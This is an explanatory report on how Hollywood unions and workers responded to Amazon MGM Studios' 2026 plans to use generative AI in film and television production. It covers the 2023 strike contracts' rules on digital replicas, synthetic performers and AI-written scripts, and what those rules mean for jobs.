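# How Hollywood's unions and creative workers responded to Amazon MGM Studios' AI production plans

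## What Amazon announced in February 2026, and who was affected

Amazon MGM Studios, Amazon's film and television arm, took its present form when Amazon closed an $8.5 billion purchase of Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer (MGM), which Reuters described as the moviemaker behind the Rocky and James Bond films. In February 2026 the studio announced a plan to use artificial intelligence (AI) to produce films and series faster and at lower cost. Hollywood had gone through two long strikes in 2023, both partly over AI, and several of its main labour contracts were about to expire. Over the rest of the year, actors, writers, stunt performers, animators and their unions responded in contract negotiations, in public statements and, in one actor's case, by refusing to sign a consent form.

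Reuters broke the news on 4 February in *Exclusive-Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), which Interaksyon in the Philippines reprinted in full as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026). Albert Cheng, who leads the studio's AI work, told Reuters that with costs so high, "it really is hard to make more", and hard to take great risks. If a studio's budget stays level while each title gets more expensive, it will make fewer titles, and it will be warier of unusual ones because each failure costs more. Cheng wanted AI to speed up parts of the process so that the same budget would pay for more.

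In March, Cheng told Axios, in *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), that the studio could make five films for what it would typically spend on one. That would cut the cost of a film by four-fifths, but he gave no budgets to support the claim. He also said that Amazon was putting the savings into more productions. Even if it reinvests every dollar, a film made for a fifth of the usual cost has to cut something, whether shooting days, sets or people, and the new spending may not go to the trades that lost work.

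Amazon gave an assurance that writers, directors, actors and character designers would be involved at every stage of the plan. In the same story, Reuters also reported that Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, partly because of AI.

Amazon planned to open a closed beta (an invitation-only test version) to industry partners in March and expected to have results to share by May. In May, at an industry event called AI on the Lot, the studio and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, announced the GenAI Creators' Fund, a programme of grants for filmmakers. The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform* described the software that recipients would use, by then named Project Nara. Nara was still in beta in June, according to *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (2026).

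### AI Studio and its tools

AI Studio, the unit behind the plans, dates from August 2025. That month Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, reorganised his executives and moved Cheng from running the American side of Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, to a new job overseeing AI investment and tools. In a memo to staff quoted in TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising*, Hopkins cited the "lightning-fast speed" at which AI was changing the company's work. Cheng had previously held senior business and digital posts at Disney and ABC, and had been chief operating officer of Amazon's studio.

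Cheng called AI Studio a "startup" and followed Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rule that a team should be small enough to feed with two pizzas. Most of its staff were product engineers and scientists, with a smaller creative and business group. In that smaller group, TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division* listed a head of live action (Newman, previously co-head of films), a head of animation (Jessica Fan) and a head of business development (June Lee). Broadcast's *Albert Cheng-led division is paying up to £135,000 per year* reported a hiring spree that included creative executives for generative AI. Amazon usually writes the unit's name in the plural, as AI Studios.

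Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text using patterns learned from existing works. A developer first trains a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, on a collection of pictures, clips or writing, adjusting the numbers until the output resembles the collection. A user then types a description or supplies a picture, and the model generates something new to fit it. The model needs existing works to learn from, so the people who made those works have a stake in the training. The process also involves chance, so entering the same description twice will usually give two different results.

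That variation hardly matters in a single picture on social media, but it is a serious fault in a film. Suppose a script calls for a harbour pilot with a scar through her left eyebrow and a yellow coat that lacks a button. The scene has a distant shot of her on the quay, a close-up of her face, and a shot over her shoulder of a ship. An actor in costume is the same woman in all three. A video generator makes each shot as a separate clip, so the scar may change sides in the second and the missing button may reappear in the third. Filmmakers call this sameness across shots "character consistency". To achieve it, a tool has to keep one fixed version of the pilot, such as a set of reference images, and use it in every shot.

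Character consistency was part of what Cheng meant when he told Reuters that AI Studio was building "the last mile", the gap between the AI products anyone can buy and the fine control a director needs. The rest of the work is largely connecting AI tools to the established programs that artists already use and will not abandon for a text box. By May, The Decoder reported, Nara connected to Maya and Blender, which artists use for 3D modelling and animation, to Nuke, which layers images from several sources into one frame, and to Unreal Engine and Adobe's programs.

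In February, Amazon planned to use AWS and several outside providers of large language models (AI that works with text) to give filmmakers a choice of tools before and after shooting. According to The Decoder, Nara sends each task to whichever model suits it best, and combines other companies' video models with in-house ones that Amazon trains on films and series it owns. A tracking system records where each piece of content came from. Cheng had told Reuters that protecting intellectual property was essential, and that material made with the tools must not be absorbed into other companies' models. These safeguards protect Amazon's property more than they protect the performers, writers and artists whose past work is in the catalogue Amazon trains on.

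Chmielewski and Bensinger reported that the first outside partners were Robert Stromberg, known for *Maleficent*, with his company Secret City; Kunal Nayyar, an actor in *The Big Bang Theory*, with Good Karma Productions; and Colin Brady, an animator who had worked at Pixar and the effects house ILM. They were to explore the tools and how best to use them. As an example of finished work, Amazon cited its biblical series *House of David*, whose battle scenes had mixed AI images with live footage.

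### The work and the people who do it

Film and television people divide a production into stages, and the same software can touch different trades in each.

Pre-production covers everything before filming starts. Writers revise the script, producers cast it and plan the schedule, and artists design sets, costumes and characters. Storyboard artists draw the scenes shot by shot, and on bigger projects a team builds rough animated versions so the director can try out camera positions cheaply.

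Production, in the narrow sense, is the shoot. Actors, stunt performers and background actors perform on camera, while a crew handles cameras, lights, sound, costumes, make-up and sets. More people are usually working on these days than at any other point in the project, and each extra day means paying them all again.

In post-production, editors cut the footage together, visual-effects artists alter shots or add what the camera could not capture, and others finish the sound, music and colour.

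By March 2026, Axios reported, Amazon was using AI to map scenes before filming and to support effects afterwards. Cheng described how a crew could shoot something and "see near-final visuals the same day", which begins to merge the stages of production. A director who sees a nearly finished battle in the afternoon may decide against filming another hundred extras the next morning, so a post-production tool can change how many people a shoot needs. Animation has no shoot to separate the stages. Making the images is the production, so a program that makes images directly affects the core of the work.

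Most of these workers have a union, though several unions call themselves guilds. SAG-AFTRA, the Screen Actors Guild-American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, represents screen actors, stunt performers, background actors and dancers. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers and has eastern and western branches that bargain together. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors and members of their teams, such as assistant directors. The main union behind the camera is IATSE, the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees, whose local unions cover crafts from camera work to costume and editing. When IATSE and the Hollywood Basic Crafts, a group of smaller unions, opened talks in 2024, LAist reported that together they represented more than 60,000 film and television workers. The Animation Guild, which is IATSE's Local 839,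 represents animation artists and negotiates its own contract.

### How the contracts bind Amazon

The unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which has bargained for the industry since 1982 and says it negotiates 58 industry-wide agreements on behalf of hundreds of producers. Its members are otherwise rivals. LAist, in a guide to the alliance, counted Paramount, Sony and Universal among them, and noted that Netflix, Apple and Amazon had joined as streaming grew. By bargaining together, they avoid a strike against one studio while its competitors keep filming, and they all get the same minimum terms. Someone with enough standing can still negotiate better terms individually.

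The AMPTP signs union agreements for the employers that have authorized it to do so, and each agreement lists them. The DGA's *Memorandum of Agreement for Directors Guild of America Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023) describes a deal with the AMPTP on behalf of employers "which authorized the AMPTP to bargain on their behalf". The list at the back of the WGA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) includes Amazon Studios LLC, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Pictures Inc. and MGM Television Entertainment Inc. The same three names appear in the directors' agreement of June 2026, which the AMPTP (2026) published. Amazon's own companies are therefore parties to the unions' AI rules, and a union that believes they have broken a term can file a grievance and take it to arbitration.

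SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) already includes a side letter that addresses how Amazon sells its streaming service. Performers in big-budget streaming programmes receive residuals, or payments for continued use of their work, based on how many American and Canadian subscribers the service has. For programmes shot from July 2024, the formula applies 65 per cent of the standard rate below 20 million subscribers, the full rate from 20 to 45 million, and 150 per cent above that. But many people subscribe to Amazon Prime for the free delivery, which makes it hard to say how many should count as streaming subscribers. The side letter names Prime as an example of this problem and lets an arbitrator choose between the two sides' figures if they cannot agree.

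The lists name only certain companies, and the contracts cover only certain jobs at those companies. AWS, which supplies the computing, is on neither the writers' list nor the directors'. Most of AI Studio's staff are engineers, whose work Hollywood's contracts do not cover, so the unions can bargain over how a production uses a tool but have much less influence over how Amazon designs it. The agreements may not cover a programme that Amazon buys ready-made from a company that never signed them.

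The writers' contract ran to 1 May 2026. The actors' and directors' contracts both ran to 30 June, although the actors' terms would continue past that date until one side gave sixty days' written notice. Hollywood contracts generally rule out strikes during their term, so a union has the most leverage when its contract is ending. On the day of the Reuters story, Jon Avnet and Karen Gaviola (2026), negotiating for the directors, wrote to members in *A 2026 Negotiations Update* that talks would start on 11 May. They listed "the rise of AI" among the issues, along with declining production, studio mergers and the cost of health care.

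SAG-AFTRA went first, with talks due to open six days after the directors' letter, according to TheWrap's *Directors Guild to Begin Contract Negotiations With AMPTP on May 11*. Sean Astin, the union's recently elected president, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its national executive director, led the negotiations for the performers. The AMPTP's new chief negotiator, Greg Hessinger, had once been executive director of the Screen Actors Guild, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Look for New Labor Contract In a Radically Changed Hollywood*.

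Crews and animators had no such chance to negotiate. IATSE had begun a three-year deal in August 2024, and Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Members Ratify New Contract* (2024) reported that 76.1 per cent of voting members had approved an agreement running to 2027. Many of the storyboard artists, designers and animators whose daily work most resembles what AI Studio's tools produce would face those tools under terms their unions had settled before AI Studio existed.

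## What the 2023 strikes won, and what they left to the studios

The AI rules that bound Amazon when it announced its plans came out of two strikes in 2023. The writers struck for 148 days from 2 May, when their contract ended, and SAG-AFTRA's performers struck for 118 days from 14 July. According to SAG-AFTRA, the two groups had not struck together since 1960. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With 78% in Favor* put the combined shutdown of production at 191 days. Both unions wanted higher minimum pay and more money from streaming. AI was a newer grievance, and writers and actors had different reasons for raising it.

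### Why AI became a strike issue

A studio pays far less for revising a script than for writing one. Writers feared that studios would have a program such as ChatGPT write a first draft and then hire a person to revise it at the lower rate. Reynolds, in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, quoted Mike Schur, the creator of *The Good Place* and a member of the Writers Guild's bargaining committee, who thought the studios might decide before the next negotiation, in 2026, that "we don't need you". According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the guild's original demands included bans on using AI output as source material and on training AI with writers' work. The Authors Guild reported that the studios were at first unwilling to negotiate on AI.

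Actors worried about how their faces and voices would be used. In its magazine that summer, SAG-AFTRA warned that software could already create new performances from existing footage. It saw the greatest danger in a large company that had both the technology and the copyright to an actor's past work. By 2026, Amazon fit that description, as it was training models on films and series it owned.

The angriest argument was over background actors, who fill the streets and restaurants behind the leads. Announcing the strike on 13 July, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said the studios had proposed to scan a background actor for one day's pay, own the scan, and use it in any project forever without consent or further payment. Four days later, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators put the payment at half a day's pay in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023). Fran Drescher, then the union's president,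 warned members that they risked "being replaced by machines", Advocate Channel reported.

The AMPTP called the same offer "a groundbreaking AI proposal that protects actors' digital likenesses" and said it provided for consent and payment, but Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap, "It's just not true."

Later talks may explain why the two sides described the same offer so differently. By October they disagreed mostly about when a studio had to ask for consent. That month the AMPTP published a revised proposal that would require a studio to get written consent to make a replica, and new consent and payment to use it again. Crabtree-Ireland objected that, under the studios' terms, an actor would sign away rights for a whole franchise on the first day of work. Reynolds quoted him calling this "fictional consent". The signature would formally count as consent, but an actor who needs the job has little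 chance to refuse.

### Copies of real performers

The final contract was much closer to the union's position on that point. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. An "employment-based" replica is made as part of a performer's job, usually through a scan on set. An "independently created" replica is made from other material, such as old footage, and appears in a film the performer did not work on. Background actors have their own category, with weaker pay rules.

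The employer owns any digital replica it makes on a job, but cannot use it freely. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares this to the older rule on clips, under which a studio owns its footage but has to ask the actors and pay them before reusing a scene in something else.

Producers who want to scan an actor to make a digital copy of her have to give her 48 hours' notice, or tell her when they hire her if that is later. They also need her consent to the use, based on a "reasonably specific" description of it. If she agrees to a scene in which her copy stands on deck in a storm, they have to ask again before having the copy fall overboard or using it in another film. They can ask for consent to the other film at the time of hiring only if they have already identified it, described the use and engaged her to work on it, as they might for a trilogy. For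 a television series, they have to specify each episode.

An actor's consent must also be "clear and conspicuous". SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) explains that in law this means wording a person can reasonably understand, presented so that it stands out. It can be on a separate sheet or in a paragraph in capitals or bold type within the main contract, but the actor must sign or initial that paragraph separately. Her consent remains valid after her death unless she limited it. If she dies without having given it, the producer must ask her estate or, failing that, the union.

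Studios don't need consent for several uses. The main exception covers changes that leave the picture or soundtrack "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". The guide's list includes changes to make-up, costume, timing, clarity and pitch, added visual effects, and some adjustments to dialogue. Studios can also alter an actor's lip movements to fit a foreign-language version. They can use independently created replicas without consent where the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects the use, such as in satire or biographical drama.

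The producer must estimate in good faith how many days the replica's scenes would have taken with the actor present, and pay her usual daily rate or the union minimum for each day, whichever is higher. If the pilot's actor earns $2,000 a day and the storm would have needed her for three days, the studio owes her $6,000. She also receives residuals if the scenes stay in the film. She gets nothing extra if her existing fee would already have covered those days, or if she is on a flat-fee deal meant for highly paid performers. The fee for using the replica in a different film is negotiable, but can't be lower than the union's day rate. There is no minimum fee for an independently created replica.

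This formula removes much of a studio's financial reason to use a digital copy of an actor instead of filming the actor for a day, since the studio often owes the actor for that day anyway. The studio can still save the cost of the stage, lights and crew, because the performers' contract does not require it to pay crew members for a day that wasn't filmed.

A background actor gets less, because the fee for the scanning session also covers every use of the replica in the same film. If the replica does three days of crowd work, the actor earns nothing extra. If the producer uses the replica as a speaking character or in another principal role, the actor gets a principal's pay for the estimated days of work.

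Background actors won job protection instead of a daily payment. Union contracts require a production to hire a set number of background actors on union terms each day before it can bring in others, and the producer cannot fill those places with replicas. The guarantee ends above that number, though a looser rule still forbids using a person's replica to avoid hiring that person. That rule would be hard to enforce for a large crowd because the union would have to show whom the producer would have hired if it had used real actors.

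### Characters with no actor behind them

A producer can avoid replicas altogether by generating a person who does not exist. The contract calls this a synthetic performer, meaning a computer-made character who appears human, resembles no recognisable performer and does not speak with a human actor's voice. Crabtree-Ireland told KFTV (2023) that synthetic performers were the last AI point the two sides settled, on the final day of talks.

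A character that looks like a particular actor is a digital replica, so the consent rules apply. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that if a live actor provides the voice, the character is not synthetic, and the studio has to engage that actor under the contract. A producer who asks a program for a face with one named actor's eyes and another's mouth has to bargain with both actors and get their consent, even if the finished face resembles neither of them.

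When the prompt names no actor, the producer has no individual to ask for consent, but it must notify SAG-AFTRA that it plans to use a synthetic performer and bargain with the union over payment. American labour law requires employers to bargain in good faith but not to agree, so the clause doesn't let the union veto the plan. A replica of the actor who plays the pilot costs her daily rate, but the contract sets no price for an invented pilot. That depends on what the union can negotiate, which gives a producer trying to cut costs some reason to prefer the invented one.

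The notice rule also applies only to generative AI. The contract excludes "traditional AI", meaning established techniques for specific tasks, and gives computer-generated imagery and visual effects as examples. Film-makers had used digital crowds to fill stadiums for years and did not need new permission to continue. The boundary is less clear in a system like Project Nara, where one finished shot could contain work made with both kinds of AI.

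### The writers' terms

The writers' AI rules are in Article 72, a new article in the contract between the WGA and the studios. Under it, AI cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person, and its output cannot be "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts, outlines and other writing on which pay and credit depend. A studio therefore cannot credit software with the first draft and treat the human who works from it as a reviser.

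In one of the article's examples, a studio gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio has to pay at least the minimum for a complete screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material when the guild decides the writing credit. The studio also cannot use it to deny Writer A "separated rights", which the author of an original script can keep, such as the right to publish it as a book. If the studio then gives Writer A's version to Writer B, Writer B receives the ordinary rewriting fee and Writer A's draft counts towards the credit.

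This removes the saving that Schur's colleagues feared. A studio may still find an AI draft useful for testing an idea, but it cannot use one to get a script for the price of a rewrite.

The protection applies only to AI material that nobody has "previously published or exploited". Reynolds argued that a studio could get around this by publishing a generated story first, perhaps as a cheap e-book, and then hiring someone to adapt it. In the article, the companies promise not to publish AI writing in order to evade the rule, but this only partly fixes the problem because the guild would have to prove why the company published the story.

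Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from generative AI, though this rule does not require them to tell audiences. Writers may use AI themselves if the company consents and they follow its policies, and the resulting script still counts as their own literary material. The company may refuse, for instance because it fears that AI text would weaken its copyright. It cannot require writers to use a program that writes scripts as a condition of employment, but it can require them to use one that checks for plagiarism.

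### What neither contract settled

Neither union won a ban on generative AI. Reynolds noted that SAG-AFTRA had not asked for one, partly because its members could earn money by licensing their likenesses.

The largest issue the contract left open was whether scripts could be used to train AI. A film script is usually a work made for hire, which means the employer is legally its author and owner, so writers cannot simply rely on copyright to keep it out of a model. The guild had wanted the contract to prohibit such training. Under Article 72, each side instead reserved its rights, and the guild remained free to argue, with no guarantee of winning, that training on scripts infringes the rights that some writers retain. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Amazon MGM Studios, to demand action against what it called the theft of writers' work by AI companies,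 according to WGA's guide *Artificial Intelligence*. The guide also describes the licensing rules added in 2026.

Performers were in a similar position. In July 2023 their negotiators had complained that the studios wanted to train AI on actors' images and performances without consent or payment. The consent rules in SAG-AFTRA's guide to the final contract cover replicas, alterations and prompts that name an actor, but not training. A model can learn from thousands of performances without producing a recognisable copy of anyone, so an actor's work could contribute to a synthetic performer without the actor having a right to refuse.

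The contracts also set no limit on how many jobs AI could replace. The background actors' hiring numbers gave partial protection, as did rules on the size of writers' rooms, which the WGA won mainly for other reasons. According to the WGA's summary, a studio that has ordered a series must hire at least three writers for six episodes or fewer, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless a single writer is responsible for every episode. Software cannot fill one of those places, because it is not a writer under the contract. But these are minimum numbers for particular kinds of work on productions that go ahead. A studio can still write a smaller cast, schedule fewer shooting days or buy fewer series.

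The performers' agreement had no rules for storing scans securely, and SAG-AFTRA told members to rely on state privacy laws while it pressed the studios for more. The union also acknowledged that if an actor had consented to a particular use before a strike, the studio could go ahead with that use during the strike. The union expected this to make little difference, since the studio could not go beyond the use already agreed.

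Both unions secured regular meetings with the companies about AI. The companies had to meet with the writers' guild at least twice a year if it asked, under confidentiality agreements. The meetings with both unions gave union officials a way to learn what a studio intended, but no power to stop it.

### The fight over ratification

SAG-AFTRA's national board approved the deal in November 2023 with 86 per cent in favour, and the deal then went to the members for a vote. Some actors, including several on the board, publicly criticised the AI terms.

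Shaan Sharma, a board member who had voted no, said in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent. It's coercion." A studio could refuse to hire an actor who would not agree to a replica, and most actors need the work. Other critics thought that phrases such as "substantially as scripted" and "reasonably specific" would leave too much to the companies' judgement. Members also complained that they were voting on an 18-page summary before seeing the full contract. Union negotiators replied that this was normal practice because lawyers for both sides were still drafting the final text.

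The actor Matthew Modine went further. In a statement quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2023), an outlet hostile to the deal, he called the word "consent" "purposefully vague" and warned that an employer could regenerate a performer however it liked, forever. The contract does not support that warning, because a studio must get consent again for a new use or a new film.

Sharma's objection is better supported. In a March 2024 bulletin on consent, SAG-AFTRA said that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a replica. It added that producers could already do this before the contract, and that actors would now at least know in advance. The rule against collecting consent for unrelated future films at the time of hiring protects an actor's later career, but it does little for someone deciding whether to accept a scan for the job on offer. A star can refuse much more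 safely than an actor hired for a day.

Drescher dismissed the critics as "naysayers". She said the union should accept imperfect terms, getting as much wording as it could and coming back for more, because "if there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build". Crabtree-Ireland argued that no strike, however long, could have stopped AI. He also argued that staying on strike would not have increased the union's leverage, though nobody could test that claim. In its published answers to members' questions, SAG-AFTRA also warned that the studios might well withdraw concessions they had already made if members voted no.

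On 5 December the members approved the contract by 78.33 per cent to 21.67, on a turnout of 38.15 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA members easily ratify new contract after actors’ strike* (2023) noted that this was a wider margin than in 2017 or 2020, so the AI dispute did not produce an unusually large protest vote. About three in ten of all members voted yes and one in twelve voted no. Most did not vote, so their opinion of the AI terms is unknown.

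### AI Studio's plans under the 2023 rules

These terms were still in force in February 2026, and they treat some of the uses Amazon described very differently from others. The directors' contract reserves directors' duties for humans and requires a studio to consult the director before using generative AI on creative elements, but, as Reynolds observed, it does not give the director the final decision.

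| What the studio had to do | Uses of the tools |
|---|---|
| Obtain a performer's consent, usually with payment | Keeping a real actor's likeness consistent across generated shots; changing a filmed performance beyond the permitted adjustments; generating a face from a named actor's features |
| Give notice, disclose or consult | Putting an invented human character in a role (notice to SAG-AFTRA and bargaining over pay); handing a writer text from a language model (disclosure to the writer); using generative AI for creative elements (consultation with the director) |
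| Decide for itself, as far as the writers' and performers' contracts were concerned | Mapping scenes before filming; generating landscapes, sets and weather; producing same-day previews of effects; training in-house models on films Amazon owns, subject to any legal challenge |

Much of what AI Studio emphasised, planning scenes and finishing effects, belongs in the last row. Those uses mainly affect storyboard artists, set builders and effects crews, who were not parties to either 2023 settlement. A shot of a harbour pilot on a quay can change rows as the production alters it. If the pilot is a copy of an actor, the studio needs the actor's consent. If software invented the pilot, the studio owes the performers' union notice and a negotiation over pay. If the shot shows only the quay and the sea, neither the performers' union nor the writers' guild has any say in how the studio makes it.

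## Amazon's promise that creators stay in charge, and the first responses

The 2023 contracts left some decisions to the studio, and Hollywood's workers had only Amazon's assurances about how it would make them. Amazon executives gave these assurances several times in 2026, in interviews and at conferences, and the wording changed during the year.

### What Amazon said

In a Reuters story of 4 February, reprinted by Interaksyon, Cheng said AI "can accelerate, but it won't replace, the innovation and the unique aspects" that people bring to the work. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Slash Film Production Times* presented this as a denial that AI would replace humans. That is a bigger claim, because a studio could keep everything innovative and unique about human work and still hire fewer people.

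Amazon's list of people who would stay involved at every stage, from writers to character designers, left out editors, effects artists, stunt performers and camera crews. Amazon also gave its own office staff no such assurance, and its recent layoffs had affected Prime Video. Reuters linked those layoffs partly to AI, but Broadcast wrote that the latest round, which cut 16,000 jobs, was not directly tied to investment in AI.

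Cheng gave a broader assurance, one that included crews, the same day at NATPE Global, a television trade conference in Miami. He called AI "an enhancement not a replacement" for people in front of the camera and behind it, Broadcast reported, and said he was not looking to replace human actors. But he also said that the rules for using AI were "ripe for defining" and that Amazon was moving quickly to define them, so he was making the promise before anyone had written the rules for carrying it out.

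Cheng made his firmest commitment in March. He told Axios that Amazon followed a "creator in the loop" model, in which AI is used throughout production while humans make the decisions. The phrase adapts "human in the loop", an engineering term for a system that needs a person's judgement at some point before it acts. Cheng then said, "We'll always use human writers, actors, directors, heads of departments, among others." That commitment rules out a film with no human actors, but it would allow one with six human actors and a generated crowd. It also names heads of departments but not the people who work under them, who could be covered only by "among others".

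Cheng gave a commercial reason for the pledge, which makes it easier to believe. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created, so Amazon would have trouble stopping anyone from copying a film that software made alone. "In order for us to protect copyright," he said, Amazon needed human input in every part of the creative process. That gives the company a reason to keep people involved for as long as the law stays as it is. But the law requires only that a person make the creative choices and sets no minimum number of people. It also gives Amazon less reason to keep actors than writers or directors, because a human script and human editing could support a copyright in much of a film whose characters were all synthetic, though perhaps not in the generated images themselves.

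By late May, Cheng was saying that crews might shrink. Amazon was then hosting AI on the Lot at its studio in Culver City, California, an event that had grown from 650 attendees in 2023 to about 2,000. Next TMT's *Amazon AI chief Albert Cheng to Hollywood* summarized his message as "Me and (maybe) you are going to be making a lot more shows". In *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*, an interview with Samantha Masunaga of the Los Angeles Times, he said that AI "can't make decisions" and that people were "still responsible for the output". When Masunaga asked about productions that used to need far more people, he replied, "You may have smaller crews, but we'll do more of them". In February he had spoken of enhancing the people behind the camera. Now that he was suggesting each production might need fewer of them, his assurance depended on how many productions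 there would be.

In September Kelly Day, Prime Video's head of international, told the Royal Television Society's convention in London that AI was "the next shift" and "the biggest yet", according to Priestley's *Prime Video exec sets out vision for AI in the creative industries* (2026). If Day is right about the size of the change, a pledge that covers only the most senior creative jobs leaves many other workers unsure about theirs.

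### The case for cheaper production

Jon Erwin, the creator of *House of David*, made the best argument for Amazon's plans onstage with Cheng in Miami. Chattaway, in *Newsbites*, quoted him blaming lost jobs on "the escalating cost of production, combined with the time of creation". When a project costs too much and takes too long, no studio approves it, and nobody gets hired. Erwin therefore called AI tools "an antidote to job loss". He said that the first season of his series cost less than one episode of some larger streaming shows and employed 600 people. If no studio would have paid the usual price for a biblical epic, those 600 jobs depended on the series being cheap to make.

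Cheng also said that a big series such as *Fallout* takes 24 months to produce and loses a lot of its audience between seasons. That makes it more likely to be cancelled, which would put everyone who works on it out of a job, including people whose work AI would never affect. Producing effects faster might save some of these series.

He also thought AI could bring filming back to Los Angeles. A production that generates its backgrounds can shoot on a local soundstage and has less reason to travel to London. At AI on the Lot he asked for tax incentives for "AI assisted" production, as creativetechorbit reported in *Amazon Exec Advocates for "AI Assisted" Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*. He told Masunaga that he had raised the idea with "a number of bodies". Governments usually justify film subsidies by the jobs they bring, so he would have to persuade officials that California gains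 more from a small local crew than from a large one in England.

Erwin's argument is convincing for a project that would not otherwise exist, but less so for a studio that already has a large budget and plans to spend the same amount differently.

### More jobs, but perhaps less work

"Creator in the loop" is a promise about who makes decisions, so a director could approve every frame of a battle and still work with a tenth of the usual effects crew. Writers had anticipated this problem. Henerson (2026), in the Writers Guild's magazine, recalled that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, studios were already looking for speed-ups, "piling more work onto fewer writers". Such a room would have fewer writers, even if those who remained were fully in charge of their scripts.

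Cheng told Masunaga that smaller productions finish sooner, so jobs turn over faster and "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". That may be true, depending on what he counts as a job.

Suppose a studio spends $100 million on a film that employs 500 people for 100 days each, at an average of $1,000 a day. That comes to 50,000 days of paid work, and wages take half the budget. With AI tools, the studio spends the same $100 million on five films, each employing 120 people for 40 days at the same daily rate. It can now report 600 jobs, a fifth more than before, but paid work falls by more than half to 24,000 days, and wages take 24 per cent of the budget.

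These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any studio. The days of work a studio provides equal its budget times the share it spends on wages, divided by the average daily wage, regardless of how many productions it makes. If the budget and daily pay stay the same, the amount of work can grow only if wages take a larger share of the budget, and a tool that does in an afternoon what used to take a team a month reduces that share. Cheng described a fixed budget when he said Amazon wanted to make more shows with "the same amount of money that we spend". More shows might eventually bring in more subscribers and a bigger budget, and cheaper tools might let producers make epics they could never have afforded before, but neither is assured.

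Shorter jobs can also make it harder for film workers to earn a steady income and qualify for health coverage. Workers often go unpaid between productions, and their union health plans generally require a minimum number of hours or amount of earnings.

The effect would differ by trade. Every series needs a director and a lead cast, and most need a room of writers, however small the rest of the production is. Five cheap films therefore create more openings for directors and leading actors than one expensive film does. But the number of set builders, background actors and effects artists hired depends mostly on the size of each production. In the March pledge, Cheng named the people who stand to gain most from a larger number of smaller films. Amazon may well keep that promise, but it would do little for other workers.

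### A promise no union can enforce

A union can take a broken contract term to arbitration, but it cannot enforce what Cheng told Axios if he changes his mind or a successor takes over.

His statement that "We'll always use human ... actors" sounds stricter than the contract's duty to give notice and bargain, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) describes. Amazon could have offered to put the promise in writing and specify how many roles it covered, and the union could then have enforced it.

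Amazon's public promise still gives creative workers some leverage. The company needs well-known filmmakers to try its tools, and they would notice if it publicly broke its word. Union negotiators can also quote an executive's statement in bargaining and ask why the company will not put it in a contract.

### Emily Blunt and Tilly Norwood

The Reuters story said that A-list actors such as Emily Blunt feared AI would make their jobs obsolete. Blunt had been talking about something other than Amazon's plans, four months earlier. The Independent's *Amazon will use AI to speed up TV and film production* ran the same text under a headline that said Amazon was going ahead "despite outcry", so a reader could easily conclude that Blunt was part of an outcry against Amazon.

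In autumn 2025, while Blunt was promoting a film on a Variety podcast, the host told her about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that its creator was presenting as an actress. "Good Lord, we're screwed," Blunt said, according to Fortune (2025), before appealing to talent agencies: "Come on, agencies, don't do that." She addressed the agencies because Norwood's creator, the Dutch actress and producer Eline Van der Velden, had told a summit in Zurich that one of them might soon sign the character. Blunt's views had not softened by June 2026, when Dark Horizons' *Emily Blunt Rejected AI For “Disclosure Day”* quoted her as "terrified" of AI. She was not discussing Amazon on either occasion.

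Norwood caused alarm even though, as Michigan Public (2025) noted, she had appeared only in monologues to the camera on social media, and nobody knew whether the software could play a scene with other actors. SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, called her "an artificially intelligent construct". Melissa Barrera, Simu Liu and Mara Wilson were among the other actors who spoke out. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) reported Van der Velden's reply that the character "represents experimentation, not substitution". Van der Velden also compared AI to a new paintbrush.

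TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* includes a statement the union issued on 30 September 2025. It said that creativity should remain "human-centered", the word Cheng would use for Amazon's approach in March. The union also objected that the program behind Norwood had been trained on countless performers' work "without permission or compensation", and it reminded producers of their duty to give notice and bargain. Cheng attached neither of those conditions to the term. Amazon trains its in-house models on films it owns, which avoids part of the union's objection because the company has the copyright owner's permission, though it has not necessarily asked the actors.

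### What the unions said, and did not say

Neither SAG-AFTRA nor the WGA appears to have issued a statement on the Reuters report in February or March, and Reuters quoted no union in its story. Contract talks may partly explain the silence. SAG-AFTRA began negotiating with the studios, including Amazon, on 9 February, five days after the story, and the talks ran until a recess on 15 March, according to the AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). A union that could put its demands to Amazon in private had less need for a press release, so the silence should not be taken as approval.

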